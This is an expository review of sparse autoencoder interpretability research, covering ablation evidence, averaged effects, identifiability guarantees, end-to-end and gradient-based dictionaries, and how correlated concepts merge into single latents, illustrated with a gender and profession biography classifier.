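Comparisons with random components help to rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have done as much damage. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, on matching words to labels given in the prompt. Ablating nine latents that were active throughout the task reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent on prompts the model had answered correctly. Ablating nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average.

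Ablation results can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaced models' learned attention patterns with equal attention to all tokens. Accuracy on data like the training data fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but accuracy on other data changed substantially. The paper suggests that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but become unreliable elsewhere, and concludes that a failed ablation is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) discusses a related difficulty, the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated attention layer, so the ablation understates that layer's contribution.

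An intervention can also err in the opposite direction. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a group of directions can change a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, which the model was not using for the feature in question. The change in output then does not show how the model normally produces that output.

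For these reasons, Joshi and colleagues hold that an ablation supports claims of the form "changing this component changes this metric on these inputs", but does not show that the component is *the* mechanism, because another route through the network may produce the same effect. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends partly on how they interpreted common verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may have meant loosely.

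### Effects that averages hide

Researchers usually report an effect averaged over many inputs, and this average may describe few of them. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, gives an example from a standard task in which a model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Averaged over the whole dataset, one latent seemed important, but it was active only when the repeated name came first in the opening clause, as "John" does here, and not when the sentence began "When Mary and John". If such a latent has an effect of 0.4 on half the sentences and none on the rest, the reported average is 0.2, which is not its effect on any of the sentences.

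Effects in opposite directions can also cancel when averaged, and the two-term classifier is an extreme case. Multiplying its score by P gives a margin of 0.5 + 2PG, which is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Ablating G changes this margin by −2PG, which is −2 for female nurses and male professors and +2 for male nurses and female professors. The average effect of G on the balanced set is therefore zero. Ablating P changes the margin by −0.5 for everyone. A ranking by average effect would put profession first and gender last, although gender determines every answer the classifier gives.

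The cancellation disappears on the ambiguous set, where the average effect of G is −2. With this metric, at least, the ambiguous set is therefore better for detecting that the classifier uses gender, even though it cannot expose gender as a proxy. On balanced data, a researcher can avoid the problem by averaging the absolute values of the effects or by reporting each of the four groups separately. The research note recommends publishing the variance next to the mean, which would also have revealed the problem here.

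A latent may affect the model's output on every input, but in a different way each time. Hoang and colleagues removed each of 239 latents in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's scores for all possible next tokens. The latents were reliably active in copying, labelling, rule-following and translation tasks. Only three had an effect in one consistent direction, although for 159 the analysis found no definable pattern. A latent that takes part in copying plausibly has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so a single number for its effect would be hard to interpret.

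### Used or unused, intended or proxy

The two-term classifier's weight on G determines whether it uses gender, but whether gender is a proxy depends on the data and on what the designer wants. Moving from the ambiguous set to the balanced one doesn't change the weights, and setting the weight of G to zero wouldn't change anything about nurses or professors. A classifier can therefore use or ignore a signal regardless of whether that signal is intended or a proxy.

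Subject-verb agreement is an example of an intended signal that a model uses. To continue "The athlete that the managers like", a model has to choose "does" over "do" by matching the verb to "athlete" rather than "managers". Marks and colleagues found latents in Pythia-70M that detect the number of the main subject and others that carry this information past the end of the relative clause. The circuit they interpreted by hand accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

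The biography experiments show that whether a proxy is used can change while the language model stays the same. When Marks and colleagues trained their probe on the ambiguous set, its answers on balanced data matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time. When they trained it on the balanced set, the figure was 49.4 per cent, about the rate expected if gender played no part. Pythia-70M was the same in both cases, so a latent for female-related words would have fired on the same biographies, although the two trained probes differed in how much they relied on that information.

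An intended signal that goes unused is harder to document, because an ablation may also have no effect if the model compensates or the metric is insensitive. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a possible case in models trained on gene activity in single cells. Zeroing the five attention heads that best matched known regulatory relationships between genes did not affect performance on a test based on gene perturbations. But these heads may track a proxy, since, as the title indicates, attention patterns may reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes regulate others. The two-term classifier offers a cleaner example. If its score were just 2G, the activations could still represent profession accurately, but the classifier would not use it.

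A faithful dictionary describes the model as it is, so it should have a latent for each concept the model represents, including unwanted ones. Intervening on a latent should affect the output only if the classifier uses that concept. Finding a gender latent with a large effect is therefore a success for the dictionary, even though it exposes a fault in the classifier. A dictionary without that latent would describe the model less accurately, even if it looked more reassuring.

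| | Intended signal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | Example: the subject's number, when Pythia-70M chooses a verb. The dictionary should contain a latent for number, and ablating it should change the choice of verb. | Example: gender, in the classifier trained on the ambiguous set. The dictionary should contain a latent for gender, and ablating it should change the classifier's score. |
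| Not used by the model | Example: profession, in a classifier with the score 2G. The dictionary should contain a latent for profession, and ablating it should change nothing. | Example: gender, in the classifier trained on the balanced set. The dictionary should contain a latent for gender, and ablating it should change little or nothing. |

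## Why dictionary training guarantees neither sense

Training a standard SAE requires only a sample of activations from one layer. It does not involve the later layers, which determine what the model does with those activations, or the people and events that the text describes. Training could therefore produce the same dictionary even if the later layers used different concepts or the events had different causes.

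### Two models with the same activations

Suppose that a layer represents each biography as

h = p·f₁ + g·f₂

where f₁ and f₂ are directions of length one at right angles to each other. (They are fixed directions here, not the activations of latents.) The number p is 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor, and g is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Models A and B are the same up to this layer. After it, A computes f₁·h, which equals p, and B computes f₂·h, which equals g. Each answers "nurse" if its score is above one half.

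| Biography | Activation h | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | f₁ + f₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Male professor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Male nurse | f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Female professor | f₂ | 0 | 1 |

The SAE's loss depends on h and its reconstruction, not on either score. With the same biographies and random starting values, training produces identical dictionaries for A and B. At best, this dictionary has one latent for f₁ and one for f₂. Ablating the profession latent makes A label every nurse a professor but changes none of B's answers. Ablating the gender latent makes B label every woman a professor but has no effect on A. The ablations reveal this difference because they run the later layers, which SAE training leaves out.

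The two biography probes of Marks and colleagues nearly fit this case. Both take their input from the same frozen Pythia-70M, so any dictionary for that model describes the activations both probes use, but only one probe relies heavily on gender.

### Two worlds with the same text

The second case concerns the world that produced the text. Suppose that in each of two worlds, 40 per cent of published biographies describe female nurses, 40 per cent male professors, 10 per cent male nurses and 10 per cent female professors. In the first world, gender affects profession through upbringing and hiring. Among people in these two professions, 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men are nurses, and websites publish every biography. In the second world, gender has no effect on profession and the four groups are equally large, but websites publish 80 per cent of the biographies of female nurses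 and male professors and 20 per cent of the others. People write biographies the same way in both worlds.

In one world, gender influences profession and websites publish every biography. In a second world, gender has no effect on profession, but the two are correlated in published biographies because of how websites select them. A classifier that guesses profession from gender is right 80 per cent of the time in both worlds. If websites in the second world start publishing every biography, the classifier's accuracy there falls to 50 per cent, while it stays at 80 per cent in the first.

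The two worlds have the same distribution of text, so a language model trained in the same way on text from either would have the same weights and activations, and an SAE trained on those activations would contain the same latents. This is the familiar difficulty of inferring causes from correlations. Passing the text through a language model and then an SAE cannot add information about the world that the text never contained. Training doesn't depend on the designer's intentions either, so a designer who wanted to predict gender and regarded profession as the proxy would get the same dictionary.

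### Indirect evidence of use

The two-model case may seem contrived because models tend to represent what helped them during training. The presence of a direction for gender is therefore some evidence that the model uses gender. Experiments support this. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that, from layer 3 of GPT-2 onward, prediction loss changes faster when an activation moves along the difference between two real activations than when it moves in a random direction. If activations are sums of concept directions, the difference between two of them is also a combination of concept directions, so the result suggests that the later layers are especially sensitive to those directions.

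But this is evidence only that the model uses a concept for something, not that it uses the concept for a particular answer. Representing both gender and profession helps a language model predict text, since gender helps it choose between "he" and "she" and profession helps it predict words like "ward" or "lecture". These uses don't determine which of the two a profession classifier will rely on.

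The dictionary may also reflect the SAE's training texts more than the model. An informal post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, describes a hypothetical language model that was not trained on Wikipedia. An SAE trained on its activations for Wikipedia pages might still learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, because such a latent helps to compress those activations. According to the post, a model is likely to use concepts that are common in its own training data, but the concepts in the data and those the model uses probably don't always match.

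Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, provide evidence that dictionaries are not simply products of the dataset. They trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using several text collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without Wikipedia. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions in one dictionary had a close match in another, compared with at most 15 per cent of principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Shared directions are more likely to belong to the model's representation, but the experiment did not test whether the model uses them.

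A more basic problem is that reconstruction error measures how large a concept's contribution to the activation is, not how much it affects the output. Suppose the layer's activation is

h = 3p·f₁ + 0.1g·f₂

and the model's score is 10(f₂·h), which equals g. Leaving profession out of the reconstruction costs a squared error of 9 for every nurse, while leaving gender out costs 0.01 for every woman. An SAE with room for one latent would keep profession, although the model uses only gender. Even with room for both, an L1 penalty of 0.2 or more would keep the gender latent switched off, because it reduces each activation by λ/2.

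Real models show the same mismatch. Olmo and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the size of a random change to an activation and its effect on the model's loss. Changes of the same size could differ in effect by up to a factor of a thousand, depending on their direction.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a direction that a standard dictionary preserved although the model hardly used it. It was the direction along which activations in layer 10 of GPT-2 small vary most. They replaced each activation's component in this direction with the component from another text, excluding the first token because its activation is an extreme outlier. This changed the model's predictions less than the same replacement in any of the next 29 principal directions. The dictionary nevertheless reconstructed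 the component faithfully, and 593 of its latents formed a cluster pointing partly away from this direction. They conclude that there is "only indirect reason" to believe that a standard dictionary's directions matter to the network.

### Objectives that involve the rest of the model

If the trouble is that training ignores the later layers, an obvious remedy is to include them. Braun and colleagues do this with end-to-end training. They replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and compare the output ŷ with the model's normal output y:

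L = KL(ŷ, y) + λS(f)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The model's weights stay fixed, and the second term is the usual sparsity penalty.

End-to-end training distinguishes models A and B. A's output depends only on profession, so its end-to-end dictionary needs one latent, for f₁, while B's needs one for f₂. Braun and colleagues compared a standard and an end-to-end dictionary for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the model's prediction loss by about the same amount. The standard dictionary averaged 69.4 active latents per token, and the end-to-end dictionary averaged 27.5. By this measure, many of the standard dictionary's active latents contribute little to the output.

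However, matching the model's output does not uniquely determine the dictionary. If the sparsity term only counts active latents, a dictionary for B could replace f₂ with f₂ + 5f₁ without changing the loss, because B ignores the f₁ direction. Something similar may happen in GPT-2. Two end-to-end dictionaries trained from different random seeds had quite different latents. The end-to-end dictionary also changed the activations in later layers much more than the standard one did, so a dictionary can preserve the model's output while changing how the model computes it.

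Braun and colleagues therefore tried a third loss, which adds the squared reconstruction error at all later layers. The resulting dictionary used 36.8 latents per token, was stable across seeds and kept later activations close to the originals. It also reconstructed the nearly unused direction in layer 10 poorly, as one would hope. But the extra term rewards matching later activations whether or not they affect the output, so it can bring back some concepts that don't.

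The gradient SAE of Olmo and colleagues keeps reconstruction error as its loss but changes which latents may take part. Instead of ranking latents by their values zᵢ, as an ordinary TopK SAE does, it ranks them by

zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ·∇ℓ|)

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation, and β sets how much the gradient counts. Suppose the profession latent has a value of 3 and lies along a direction with no effect on the loss, while the gender latent has a value of 0.1 and the loss changes at a rate of 10 along its direction. With β = 0, profession wins by 3 to 0.1. With β = 10, gender wins by 10.1 to 3.

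In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, adding a latent's direction to the activation raised the probability of the latent's associated words over five times as much, on average, for a gradient SAE as for an ordinary TopK SAE. This was mostly because the gradient SAE had fewer latents with no effect on their associated words. The gradient is still a local estimate, so, like attribution patching, it can miss a concept whose effect has saturated.

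Transcoders change the dictionary's reconstruction target to the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's activation separately. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained a wider, sparsely active layer to approximate an MLP by predicting its output from its input, so the latents describe a step of computation. If the MLP in model A passes on only profession and the one in B only gender, their transcoders will differ even though the inputs are the same. But if the models diverge only at a later layer, the transcoders for this MLP will be the same. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a broader version, the cross-layer transcoder, which predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. It covers more of the computation, though a later layer may still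 not use what an MLP produces.

All these methods improve the evidence about use, but showing what a given latent does for a given task still requires an ablation. None of them can distinguish the two worlds, because the same text and model produce the same outputs, gradients and MLP activations, so any loss computed from them is the same. A dictionary that matches use more closely can even be less helpful to someone looking for the intended signal. For example, the end-to-end dictionary for B correctly leaves out profession, because the classifier ignores it.

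### What identifiability results promise

A different line of research concerns when the data determine what a dictionary learns. A method is identifiable if, given enough data, it can arrive at only one answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the latents. Identifiability fails on the ambiguous set because p always equals g there, so every activation is either 0 or f₁ + f₂. Any two directions with that sum fit the data equally well, and so does a single latent for the sum. A dictionary trained on general web text has a better chance of separating f₁ and f₂, since such text mentions some male nurses and female professors.

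The weakest useful guarantee is that training twice gives the same result. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adopt this criterion because nobody can check whether an SAE has recovered the "true" concepts without already having access to them. They require independent training runs to produce nearly the same directions and latent activations. Matching directions do not guarantee matching latent activations. For example, if three latents have directions in the same plane, more than one pair of them may be able to reconstruct the same model activation.

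Their guarantee needs accurate reconstruction, densely sampled data and enough variety in which latents occur together that no two always do. The directions that occur together must also be distinct enough that, for the combinations found in the data, the norm of the reconstruction is close to the norm of the vector of latent activations. These conditions make a dictionary reproducible. Models A and B would get the same dictionary under them, but the conditions don't establish which of its latents either model uses.

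Peng and colleagues promise more, but they have to assume more. They assume that the model's representation really is a sparse sum of "atomic" features with well-behaved directions, and that the SAE has a suitable sparsity level and comes reasonably close to the lowest possible loss. The data must also include texts in which each atom occurs without each of the others. Under these assumptions, an SAE with m latents recovers every atom i for which

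pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

Here pᵢ is the proportion of texts that contain the atom, T(m) is the sum of these proportions for all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover the common atoms that smaller ones recover, along with additional atoms. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents did reappear in all the larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 latents.

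Under this theorem, training recovers the model's directions in order of how common they are in the data. The guarantee can therefore cover a common concept that has no effect on the output and exclude a rare one that determines it. A second theorem allows some atoms to occur only when a more general one does, as "jazz" occurs only with "music". In that case, it guarantees latents that fire on the right texts, but not that their directions are unique.

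The assumption of a sparse linear representation is uncertain. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that testing it will require tools that separate the structure an SAE imposes from the structure already in the network.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, connect the model's directions to variables outside it. They assume that a set of underlying concepts generates each text and that the model encodes these concepts linearly. They then train an autoencoder on the difference δ between the activations of two texts instead of on single activations. In the biography example,

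δ = Δp·f₁ + Δg·f₂

where Δp and Δg are the differences in profession and gender. If the two people differ only in gender, δ lies along f₂. With an encoder r and a decoder q, the method solves

minimise E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖²

subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β

E is the average over pairs, and ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. In practice, the method limits the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. Nobody has to label the concepts or say which ones differ within a pair.

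Reconstruction alone would recover only the plane containing f₁ and f₂, since any two independent directions in that plane can reproduce every δ. The sparsity limit selects the right pair. If the dictionary had f₁ and f₁ + f₂ instead, a difference in gender alone would require two active latents, because f₂ = (f₁ + f₂) − f₁. The proof sets the limit, β, to the true average number of concepts that differ, so mixtures like this exceed it. It also gives the autoencoder exactly as many latents as there are varying concepts.

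The proof also assumes that the concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than the activation has dimensions. In addition, for each concept, every other concept must change in at least one pair where the first stays the same. With only gender and profession, some pairs must differ in gender alone and others in profession alone. With three concepts, pairs that differ in each combination of two are enough. The ambiguous set fails this condition because any pair that differs in gender also differs in profession, and vice versa.

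Finally, the sizes of the changes must vary continuously, which can fail to hold for yes-or-no concepts. Consider random pairs from the mixture of 40, 10, 10 and 40 per cent in the two worlds. The correct directions, f₁ and f₂, need 1.00 active latents per pair on average. A dictionary with f₁ + f₂ and f₂ needs only 0.84, because the most common difference, between a female nurse and a male professor, takes one latent instead of two. Both dictionaries reconstruct every pair perfectly and stay within the limit, so the method could return either. If the concepts varied in strength, changes in both would rarely be exact multiples of f₁ + f₂. The second dictionary would then need 1.16 latents, which would exceed the limit. Joshi and colleagues note that a weaker but more technical condition also suffices. In their tests, which included Bias in Bios, the latents tracked labelled concepts more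 closely than those of standard SAEs did.

When all the assumptions hold, the method recovers the model's directions for the concepts that generated the text, up to their order and scale. This guarantee comes closer than the others to the second sense of "causal", because the concepts are variables in the world, but it doesn't identify how those variables cause one another. The theory allows concepts to be correlated without specifying why, and the two worlds would produce the same pairs of biographies and therefore the same solution.

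A researcher can tell the worlds apart only by observing them under different conditions, for instance by collecting biographies from a website that publishes all of them. With separate latents for gender and profession, the researcher could check whether the correlation between them persists, as it would in the first world, or disappears, as it would in the second. Labels for gender and profession would allow the same check without a dictionary, so the dictionary is mainly useful for concepts that nobody has thought to label.

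## How signals that occur together end up in one latent

A useful dictionary would have one latent for gender and another for profession, but SAEs often combine concepts that occur together in their training texts. This can happen because a combined latent lowers the sparsity penalty, because the dictionary has too few latents, because too few can be active at once, or because one concept occurs only alongside another. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

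The studies of these mechanisms concern correlated concepts in general. Most of their demonstrations use abstract on-off signals, HTML attributes or the first letters of words, without treating one signal as intended and the other as a proxy. Two of the studies also score their dictionaries on a benchmark that separates an intended signal, such as profession, from a spurious one, such as gender, but the scores don't show which mechanism mixed the two. The SAE's loss doesn't depend on which signal is intended, so the results probably also apply to gender and profession, but that is an inference.

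### When a combined latent lowers the loss

In an informal post, Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the L1 penalty encourages an SAE to learn common combinations of concepts. A small calculation shows when this happens. Let f₁ and f₂ now be the directions of any two concepts, at right angles and of length one, each with strength 1 when present. A merged latent has the direction

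m = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

When both concepts are present, the activation f₁ + f₂ has length √2. Two separate latents would each fire at about 1, for a total penalty of about 2λ. The merged latent would fire at about √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

The exact losses are slightly lower because of shrinkage. A latent that matches an activation of length a fires at a − λ/2, so its share of the loss is λa − λ²/4. The table compares a dictionary of two separate latents with a dictionary that contains m and f₁. Values for λ = 0.1 are in brackets.

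| Concepts present | Loss with f₁ and f₂ | Loss with m and f₁ |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone | λ − λ²/4 (0.098) | λ − λ²/4 (0.098) |
| f₂ alone | λ − λ²/4 (0.098) | 1/2 + λ/√2 − λ²/4 (0.568) |
| Both | 2λ − λ²/2 (0.195) | √2λ − λ²/4 (0.139) |

The merged latent does badly when f₂ is alone. It points halfway between the two concepts, so it can reproduce only half of f₂'s squared length, and the other half remains as error. Merging therefore lowers the average loss only if f₂ is rarely alone:

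P(f₂ alone) / P(both) < [(2 − √2)λ − λ²/4] / [1/2 − (1 − 1/√2)λ]

At λ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.056/0.471, or about 0.12. Leaving out the λ² term, which comes from shrinkage, gives 0.124. For small penalties the threshold is roughly 1.2λ, so at λ = 0.01 it is about 0.012. How often f₁ occurs alone does not affect the comparison, because both dictionaries have a latent for it.

In biographies, for example, f₁ could stand for "woman" and f₂ for "nurse". The nurse concept then occurs alone whenever a text describes a male nurse. If a tenth of the nurses in the SAE's training texts are men, the ratio is 0.11, just under the threshold, no matter how many women in other professions the texts mention. This assumes that the model represents both concepts with equal strength, which real models may not do.

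The threshold comes from comparing only two dictionaries, and an intermediate one can have a lower loss than either. If the first latent stays at f₁ while the second turns from f₂ toward f₁, the merger is complete at 45 degrees. A small turn reduces the penalty on joint inputs in proportion to the angle but adds error on lone inputs in proportion to the square of the angle, so some turn always lowers the loss. The best angle depends on how often f₂ occurs alone relative to how often it occurs with f₁. At λ = 0.1, it is about 3 degrees when this ratio is 1, 20 degrees when it is 0.12, and 44 degrees when it is 0.05. The concepts therefore blend gradually as the ratio falls, and 0.12 is the ratio below which a full merger has a lower loss than full separation.

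A penalty that counts active latents, like JumpReLU's, gives a similar result. Merging lowers the penalty by λ on each input where both signals occur and adds an error of 1/2 on each input where f₂ occurs alone, so the threshold at λ = 0.1 is about 0.2.

A dictionary with a third latent can contain m as well as f₁ and f₂. The loss on inputs with only one concept stays the same, while the loss on joint inputs becomes √2λ − λ²/4 instead of 2λ − λ²/2. This is lower for every λ below 2.34, and shrinkage switches off the separate latents by λ = 2. Adding a latent for the combination is therefore always an improvement, no matter how often the concepts occur apart.

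However, the spare latent could have represented something else. In Till's main example, an SAE has three latents, and the data contain two common concepts and a rare third one. Leaving out the rare concept raises the loss by (1 − λ/2)² each time it occurs, which is 0.90 at λ = 0.1, while a latent for the combination lowers the loss by 0.056 each time the common concepts occur together. The combination latent therefore gives a lower total loss if the rare concept occurs less than 0.06 times as often as the common concepts occur together. A wider dictionary may have room for the rare concept, but Till points out that it also has room for more combinations, such as the same two concepts in different proportions. A comment on the post describes the extreme case. With unlimited width, an SAE could reach perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity by giving every activation its own latent.

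SAEs have learned latents for combinations of signals in both toy models and language models. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which every input was a pair of one colour and one shape, such as a red triangle. The SAEs learned latents for pairs instead of individual colours and shapes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes using a second SAE to split up the latents of an SAE trained on a language model. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A latent with a clear label can therefore still contain several others, though this need not be a fault, since Einstein is also a concept in his own right.

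The calculation also assumes that the encoder finds the activations that minimize the loss. With two concepts it can, because the encoder row for f₁ only needs a negative weight on f₂, which switches that latent off when both are present. With thousands of overlapping directions, this isn't guaranteed. Nelson and colleagues argue that the nearly linear encoder of an ordinary SAE is probably too simple to compute the best sparse activations, even for a fixed and known dictionary. The thresholds therefore show which dictionary could reach a lower loss, but training may not reach it.

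### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Concepts can also mix without any sparsity penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso show this with an SAE that has a single latent and two concepts to represent. In one of their examples, f₁ occurs alone in 30 per cent of inputs and together with f₂ in 10 per cent, and the rest are empty. The encoder and decoder share one direction of length one, at an angle φ from f₁ toward f₂. With no penalty, the average squared error is

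E(φ) = 0.5 − (0.4 cos²φ + 0.2 sinφ cosφ + 0.1 sin²φ)

The 0.5 is the average squared length of the inputs, and the expression in brackets is the part the latent captures. A latent that represents f₁ exactly has φ = 0 and an error of 0.100. The minimum is at φ = 16.8 degrees, where the error is 0.070. That direction has a cosine of 0.96 with f₁ and 0.29 with f₂. Tilting the latent toward f₂ slightly increases the error on inputs that contain only f₁, but it reduces the error on the joint inputs by more.

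An L1 penalty of 0.1 hardly moves the minimum. If the frequencies are reversed, so that f₁ occurs alone in 10 per cent of inputs and with f₂ in 30 per cent, the mixture is much stronger, with cosines of 0.76 and 0.65.

A bias changes the picture, because it can supply a constant amount of f₂. Suppose that the latent fires at 1 exactly when f₁ is present. By least squares, the best decoder direction is then

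f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)] f₂

and the best bias is P(f₂ | not f₁) f₂. The latent therefore contains f₂ only to the extent that f₁ makes it more or less likely. This matches the one-latent SAEs that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained with a bias. When the concepts were independent and f₂ had a probability of 0.2, the latent was clean and the bias contained f₂ with a strength of 0.2. When f₂ occurred in 20 per cent of inputs with f₁ and never without it, the latent's cosine with f₂ was about a quarter of its cosine with f₁. The formula gives a fifth, and the rest arises because the trained encoder also responded to f₂.

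The effect of the L1 penalty depends on the kind of correlation. When f₂ occurred in 20 per cent of inputs with f₁ and 10 per cent of inputs without it, the latent contained some f₂ at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but none at 0.1. A latent with a positive component of f₂ also fires when f₂ occurs without f₁, which increases the penalty, so a large enough coefficient removes the component. When the two percentages were swapped, the latent contained a negative component of f₂, and no increase in the coefficient removed it, because a negative component never makes the latent fire more often. The penalty also did not remove f₂ in the hierarchical case, because f₂ never occurred without f₁.

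With two latents, the SAE recovered both concepts in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even at the low penalty of 0.001. The lean caused by such a small penalty would be far too slight to notice. In these toy models, then, having too few latents causes hedging. Real dictionaries almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has concepts, since even very large dictionaries appear to miss some concepts.

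To measure hedging in language model SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If an old latent had been covering part of a concept that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, subtracted the movement along random directions, and trained an unextended copy on the same tokens for comparison. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it fell as the dictionaries grew but did not reach zero even in the widest.

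In one case from an SAE with 8,192 latents, an added latent came to represent CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most to it had responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which is used mainly to link such style sheets. Before the extension, the "rel" latent had contained part of the style-sheet concept, and its strongest examples include links to both style sheets and another kind of file.

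### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents but be unable to use enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied this with BatchTopK SAEs, in which the experimenter sets L0 directly. Their first toy model has five concepts, each present 40 per cent of the time, so an input contains two on average. One concept, f₀, is positively correlated with the other four, which are not otherwise correlated with each other. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five directions. At 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each acquired a positive component of f₀, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. When the correlations were negative, the components were also negative, and when there was no correlation, the latents did not mix concepts.

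They then used 50 concepts with random correlations and an average of 11 active per input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 concepts, while an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixtures of concepts, but many of its latents were still correct.

The reconstruction errors explain the mixing. With L0 set to 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. The trained dictionary therefore did much better on the training objective, even though it was wrong. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and by that standard they would reject a design that found the right concepts.

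Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that mixing helps whenever the limit is too low, for SAEs that use the same directions in encoder and decoder and have no biases. Start from the true dictionary and tilt latent i slightly toward concept j:

lᵢ(ε) = (fᵢ + εfⱼ)/√(1 + ε²)

The important inputs contain both concepts, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but leave room only for latent i. The error from these two concepts is then

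(mⱼ − εmᵢ)²/(1 + ε²)

At ε = 0, this error falls at a rate of 2mᵢmⱼ as ε increases. On all other inputs, the error grows only with ε², so a small enough tilt lowers the average. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training moves away from it no matter where training starts.

In their numerical example, the SAE has two latents, and only one can fire at a time. The concept f₁ occurs alone in 40 per cent of inputs and with f₂ in another 40 per cent. The true dictionary has an average error of 0.4. Replacing its f₁ latent with a 60:40 mixture of f₁ and f₂ lowers the error to 0.154. Because f₂ never occurs alone, a dictionary with one latent for f₁ and another for f₁ + f₂ would reconstruct every input perfectly.

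The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. Because the strengths are positive, its formula predicts positive mixing for any two concepts that sometimes compete for a place, even if they are negatively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the tilt reverses when the correlation is negative, but this doesn't follow from the formula. A bias would probably account for the difference. If the bias already supplies an average amount of fⱼ, a positive tilt helps only when concept j is more common than usual among the inputs on which latent i fires.

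Negative correlations may be the larger problem in language models, because most concepts are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". Amplifying such a latent would unintentionally push the model away from Harry Potter.

There is no list of true concepts for a language model, so researchers need an indirect way to detect a bad L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. If two latents each contain a component of size γ along the same third concept, this alone gives them a cosine of γ², or 0.09 for γ = 0.3. In the 50-concept model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the measure suggested an L0 of about 200 to 250, and dictionaries with an L0 near that range also did best when small probes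 classified texts from a few latents. Most publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

The check is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one, because the curve can be flat over a wide range. There may also be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others still too rarely. The check can also miss a merger confined to a single latent. If one latent combines gender and profession and no other latent contains either, its direction may not resemble any other latent's.

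Raising L0 late in training does not reliably correct bad latents. A toy SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and moved up to 11 kept many incorrect latents, while one that started at 20 and moved down learned the right ones.

### Absorption

In a hierarchy, one concept occurs only when another does. "Short" implies "starts with S", but many other words start with S too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that sparsity then leads the latent for "short" to also add the direction for "starts with S", while the latent for "starts with S" stays off on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, with one latent active instead of two.

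This is the merging calculation with P(f₂ alone) = 0. The ratio on the left is then zero, so merging lowers the loss at any penalty that leaves the latents on. Merging doesn't increase reconstruction error, because f₂ never occurs alone.

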